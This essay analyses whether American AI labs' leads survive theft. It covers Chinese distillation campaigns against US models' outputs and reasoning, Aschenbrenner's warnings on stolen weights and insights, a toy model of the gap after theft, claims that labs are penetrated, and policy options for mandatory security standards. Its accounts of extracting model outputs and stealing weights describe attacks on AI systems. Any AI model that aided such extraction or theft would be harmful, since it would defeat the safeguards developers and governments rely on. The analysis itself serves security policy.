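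The claim that distillation is the core of these companies' work is the least certain. The agencies infer it from the size and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how much the companies wanted the data but not how much it improved their models. Developers train leading models on trillions of tokens, so a few billion distilled tokens are less than 1% of the total. That share understates the data's value because a small set of well-chosen answers can teach a model a great deal late in its training. Measuring the effect would require training the same model with and without the distilled data, and neither side has published such a comparison.

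There is also evidence that DeepSeek's own work mattered. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues credit algorithmic innovations with at least part of its success. The central method in DeepSeek's paper on R1 is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and receives a reward for correct answers. This method doesn't require answers from a competitor's model, though DeepSeek could have developed good methods of its own and also trained on a rival's outputs.

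The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. But it also leaves out DeepSeek's earlier research, which would make the company's own contribution larger than the figure suggests. The figure therefore can't settle how much DeepSeek relied on distillation.

The size of the gap over time doesn't show how much distillation helped, either. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released before the alleged campaigns began, was about as far behind the best closed models at its release as Kimi K3.1 Pro was at its own. If distillation were a quick way to catch up, the gap might have shrunk more. But the leaders were also improving quickly, and the Chinese companies might have fallen further behind without distillation.

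Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as American companies get better at detecting and blocking distillation. That would be a serious problem for a company that relied mainly on distillation, but less of one for a company with strong methods of its own.

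## How much of a lead survives a theft

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known argument that American leads are illusory. He was a researcher at OpenAI who criticised its security in an internal memo. The company fired him in 2024, reportedly for leaking information. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on how artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the intellectual work of humans, might arrive by about 2027. In the chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, he argued that the trillions of dollars America would spend on AI would be wasted if China could steal the results.

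### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner thought algorithmic insights needed protection first. In mid-2024 the labs were looking for ways to keep improving their models once they ran short of training text, and he expected AGI to depend on what they found. A state that stole those methods could use them in every later model. He thought stealing GPT-4's weights without the methods behind them would not help China much.

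He also estimated that keeping the insights secret for a few years could be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more compute, because better methods were cutting the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. By comparison, he thought American export controls on chips might triple Chinese labs' compute costs.

In his view, the weights become decisive once a model can do AI research itself. Even a state that had been far behind could steal such a model and use it to automate its own research, and "any lead the US had would vanish". Protecting weights from a state takes years of preparation, so he wanted labs to start long before they had such a model.

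Aschenbrenner believed private companies could probably resist ordinary industrial espionage. Trading firms keep their secrets even though an employee could give them away in an hour's conversation, and perhaps only a few dozen people at a lab need to know the details of a given breakthrough. But he thought that if a foreign state made the theft its top priority, only the US government could stop it, by vetting staff intensively, imprisoning people who leak secrets and drawing on the NSA's knowledge of state hackers. He cited a security expert's estimate that China could probably steal AGI weights even after a private crash programme to improve security, and that getting the risk below 10% would take something close to a government project.

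### His predictions in December 2026

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that American labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, and nobody has publicly confirmed such a leak. Linwei Ding copied files from Google before the prediction, and those files described data-centre technology. The NSA, CISA and FBI made accusations in September 2026 about the outputs of American models. The agencies say Chinese companies also extracted the models' step-by-step reasoning, which might reveal something about how a lab trained them, but extracting it is not the same as stealing the lab's research.

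The lack of public evidence doesn't refute the prediction, since a stolen idea is hard to trace. Aschenbrenner's view of what secrecy would achieve is easier to check. He thought China would get stuck without the next generation of methods, which he said would likely include reinforcement learning. But after OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other labs produced their own within months, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). One of these was DeepSeek's R1, which relies on reinforcement learning. Whether the secret leaked or rivals worked it out for themselves, it gave OpenAI a lead of only months.

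Aschenbrenner also expected a few American labs to pull far ahead of open-weight models unless their secrets leaked. But the best open-weight model was only about three months behind in early December 2026. Leaked secrets could explain the small gap, but so could distillation, published research and independent discovery.

His warning about weights has held up better. He said labs were not on track to protect them from states, and according to the December 2026 assessments, OpenAI and Anthropic were still no higher than SL3.

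### A simple model of the gap

Even if a rival can steal a lab's best model, the lab may not lose its lead permanently. A simple mathematical model with illustrative numbers shows when it would.

If a rival progresses at a fraction *r* of the leader's pace, the gap between them, measured in months of the leader's progress, grows by 1 − *r* each month. A gap that starts at *G* months is *G* + (1 − *r*)*t* after *t* months. Stealing the leader's best model resets the gap to zero, and it then grows at the same rate as before.

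The table shows a rival that starts six months behind.

| Rival's pace | What it steals | Gap after 1 year | Gap after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the leader's | Nothing | 12 months | 18 months |
| Half the leader's | The best model, once, at the start | 6 months | 12 months |
| Half the leader's | The best model, at the start and every 6 months | Never more than 3 months | Never more than 3 months |
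| Rises from half to three-quarters | A steady supply of insights, but no model | 9 months | 12 months |
| Equal to the leader's | Nothing | 6 months | 6 months |
| Equal to the leader's | The best model, once, at the start | 0 | 0 |

If the leader is progressing faster than its rival, a single theft cuts its lead by six months, but the lead then grows again. If the two are equally fast, one theft removes the lead permanently. A slower rival can keep the gap small only by stealing repeatedly.

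The table also supports Aschenbrenner's emphasis on insights. After two years, the rival with a steady supply of insights is level with the one that stole a model, and after that it does better. This holds only if the leak continues, because old insights lose their value.

A gap measured this way understates the lead over a slow rival. A rival moving at half the leader's pace needs 12 months of its own work to close a six-month gap.

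The model also assumes that a thief can use what it steals at once. If copying the weights and getting them to run takes three months, the stolen model is three months old when the thief first uses it. A rival that was three months behind would gain nothing.

### What a theft is worth to a close follower

A theft is worth no more than the time it saves. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind, other states have little reason to pay for stolen weights. The thief couldn't easily make money by selling access to the model either, because the original developer has more computers and could charge less.

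Banerjee makes an exception for a model that a lab uses internally to speed up AI research. If such a model made research five times faster, a country that stole it could speed up its own research and perhaps overtake the leader. The gap between released models is a poor guide to the value of this kind of theft. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, likewise argues that America can keep or extend its lead only if it protects its unreleased models.

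Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a US congressional commission that until recently China had only limited reasons to steal AI. Lohn, who leads a research team at Georgetown University, thinks Chinese companies compete mainly to reach the most users with cheap models that are good enough, while American companies compete to build the most capable model at any cost.

Lohn thinks China's motive to steal models is growing because the newest ones give an advantage in hacking. Anthropic did not offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public, so China could not test it without stealing it. The labs also hold lists of thousands of unpatched software flaws that their models have found, and those lists would be valuable to a spy even without the models. A theft could therefore help China's intelligence services a lot even if it did little for the country's AI companies.

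### How compute limits the thief

After a theft, the gap depends on how fast each side can improve its models and how widely it can use them. Both depend on compute. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Labs use most of their compute for experiments, so a company with less compute discovers new methods more slowly.

Stolen insights don't remove this limit. A company that learned a rival's method on the day of a release would still need to train a new model, which might take three months, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. Leading labs can also copy what smaller ones publish. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation could make up for having several times less compute, but probably not ten times less.

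Stolen weights spare the thief that training run, which makes them more useful than an insight in the short term. But the thief still needs compute to run the model and build its successor. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares compute to factory production lines. A company with few lines can still make a flagship product, but not in large quantities. Moonshot AI had this problem with its own model, Kimi K3. According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, the company stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling the model in July 2026 because it lacked the compute to meet demand.

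The compute objection is weaker against a government that wants a stolen model for a few important tasks, such as finding flaws in an enemy's software. The objection also depends on America keeping its compute advantage. Aschenbrenner thought China might build data centres faster than the United States, in which case a theft that only brought China level could let it win. Epoch AI thinks the compute gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of export controls and China's difficulties in making chips, but is less sure about the longer term. Distillation also eases China's compute shortage, because American data centres produce the training data, as the Center for a New American Security points out in a June 2026 analysis.

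### When the stolen model does research

Stealing a model that does AI research would help the thief catch up and also speed up its later progress. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the newsletter AI Lab Watch, estimates that an AI that helped a lab as much as making its employees work ten times faster would speed up overall progress only about threefold, because compute matters more than labour.

Suppose the leader has such a model and a rival, six months behind and half as fast, does not. In a year, the leader makes 36 months of progress, measured at its old pace, and the rival makes six. The gap grows from six months to 36. If the rival steals the model at the start, closing the initial gap, and also triples its pace, it makes 18 months of progress and ends the year 18 months behind.

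So the theft saves the rival 18 months, three times as much as stealing an ordinary model. But it erases the lead permanently, as Aschenbrenner feared, only if the rival also has enough compute to match the leader's pace. The example probably overstates the thief's gain, because the thief could run fewer copies of the model and might not triple its pace.

Aschenbrenner argued that a theft could do great harm even if America stayed ahead. He thought a lead of one or two years would give the leader time to make superintelligence safe, while a lead of one or two months would force both sides to rush. By superintelligence he meant AI far more capable than humans.

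### Whether the labs are already penetrated

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), published in April by the American firm Gladstone AI, claimed that China had almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. It concluded that until the labs are secure, "there is no lead for us to lose". Harris and Harris had interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab employees and former intelligence officers.

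Much of Harris and Harris's evidence comes from unnamed sources. A former defence official with experience in counterintelligence judged that China had severely penetrated all the labs. A former senior intelligence official described unpublished Google research that had reached university students in China. In an earlier investigation, lab insiders told Harris and Harris that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. A former OpenAI researcher described two security flaws that together would have let someone reach and copy the company's most valuable weights, and said OpenAI had left them unfixed for months.

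The two flaws are evidence that a theft was possible, not that one happened. The insiders and the intelligence official alleged actual thefts, but outsiders can't check their accounts. Harris and Harris present the broadest claim, that China knows every American lab's algorithmic secrets, as something people "should assume", and they had no specific information about which Chinese companies had received them.

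Marc Andreessen, a technology investor whom Aschenbrenner quoted, also said his "own assumption" was that China had fully penetrated the labs. He compared the labs' security to Swiss cheese. War on the Rocks (2025), a defence website, repeated the comparison and relied on Gladstone's findings. Several prominent people therefore believe the claim, but that doesn't mean several independent pieces of evidence support it.

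The claim is also weaker evidence that leads are illusory than it seems. If China had all the labs' secrets by April 2025, its companies had more than a year and a half to use them, yet in December 2026 they still trailed in public models. Perhaps the thefts were less complete than Harris and Harris assumed, or China lacked the compute to make full use of what it stole. Harris and Harris themselves argue that stolen weights would wipe out the lead in training, but that America could still get better results from the same model if it had more compute to run it.

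They also describe a danger that the simple model leaves out. After stealing a nearly finished system, China could sabotage the American lab so that Chinese companies finished first. Sabotage slows the leader, so even a rival with less compute might overtake it.

### The AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI automates its own development within a few years. In a supplement, *Security Forecast*, Dean (2025) estimated how well a fictional leading American company would protect itself. In the scenario, China steals the company's best model in early 2027.

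| | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security level for weights, American leader | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| American staff with broad access to recent insights | 2,000 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Of these, leaking to China | 20 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Research speed-up from AI, American leader | 2× | 5× | 25× | 1,000× |
| Research speed-up from AI, Chinese leader | 1.5× | 4× | 10× | 200× |

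Dean's estimate for December 2026 was close to the assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic reported that month. He expected only level 2 for insights. His levels differ slightly from RAND's, since he defined level 3 for weights as a 95% chance of stopping criminals or insiders who try to steal them within two months.

The number of compromised employees is much less certain. Dean started from the Manhattan Project, where roughly 0.5% of important staff were spies, and assumed the share would rise to 1% in 2026. No public evidence confirms that a leading lab has 20 people leaking to China.

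Dean also polled people at AI security workshops. Of 27 who answered in November 2024, 78% agreed that a state would most likely steal a leading American model's weights before 2030, and 7% disagreed. In a later poll of ten people, the average estimate was a 47% chance that the US government would discover such a theft within a month if it happened in 2027. Both groups were small and already worried about AI security, so the results show what some specialists expect rather than how likely a theft is.

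In Dean's scenario, the theft doesn't end America's lead. In April 2027 AI speeds up American research only slightly more than Chinese research, but by December the American speed-up is five times as large as the Chinese one. These numbers are assumptions, but they show that someone can expect a theft and still expect the victim to pull ahead again.

### Who should pay for protection

Security can slow research, so it helps preserve a lead only if the slowdown shrinks the lead less than a theft would. Aschenbrenner argued that America would be better off researching at 90% speed and keeping its advantage than researching at full speed and having everything stolen.

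The simple model gives a rough test of when security is worth a slowdown. Suppose a rival starts six months behind and moves at half the leader's original pace. With no slowdown, the rival is 12 months behind after a year if there is no theft, and 6 months behind if there is a theft at the start. If security stops all thefts but slows the leader by 10%, the rival is 10.8 months behind. Security therefore gives the leader a larger expected lead if the chance of that theft would otherwise be above 20%.

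The same slowdown also sets a company back 1.2 months a year against an American rival that would otherwise move at the same pace, whether or not China ever tries to steal anything. Because the leading labs are so close together, the company could lose first place.

Stein-Perlman thinks a company should not adopt SL5 alone. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), he argued that even a company focused on safety would be under pressure from less careful competitors. He still sees a need for SL5. If a thief could immediately copy an AI that greatly speeds up research, the developer couldn't take time for safety without the thief overtaking it.

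Like the SL5 Task Force, Stein-Perlman wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 quickly when they need it. Until then, Stein-Perlman says, they should have much better security than their competitors and say openly what protection they would adopt if competition didn't hold them back. But companies can't easily prove how secure they are, so each may suspect the others of cutting corners.

There is also a case for acting alone. Stein-Perlman concedes that strong security could make a company the government's preferred partner. A company can also improve its security without reaching SL5. The LessWrong post *Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that better security matters even if it can't stop the most capable states, although it warns that security strong enough to stop them would slow safety research a lot.

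The government could remove much of the competitive problem by requiring every American lab to have the same protection. In Dean's November 2024 poll, 63% agreed that no company would successfully adopt SL5 without legal pressure or strong incentives and government help. The RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines how such rules might work by studying seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and comparing four options.

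| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces on all developers of high-risk models | High | High | High |
| Security conditions for selling AI to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation, with voluntary help from the government | Low | Low | Low |

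Mitch and colleagues think enforced standards have the best chance of stopping states. Congress would have to pass a law, and a new institute in the Commerce Department would inspect companies and try to break into their systems. The institute could suspend the operations of companies that didn't comply. The weaker options would cost companies less, but companies could avoid the stricter requirements by not taking part. Mitch and colleagues say strict rules may be justified if leading AI systems could eventually cause catastrophes, and lighter ones if the risks are more modest.

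Lohn favours mandatory federal standards and suggests applying them only to companies that can afford them, for example those with at least $500 million in revenue. He thinks that if Congress won't pass a law, the cybersecurity agency CISA might be able to issue binding directives, as another agency already does for pipelines and railways. He also wants AI companies to show they can protect their technology before they receive public support, such as financing for data centres.

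But common rules would not slow Chinese labs. Harris and Harris warn that falling behind China because of burdensome security would be as bad as falling behind because of theft, so they want the government to support tools that let researchers work quickly under high security.
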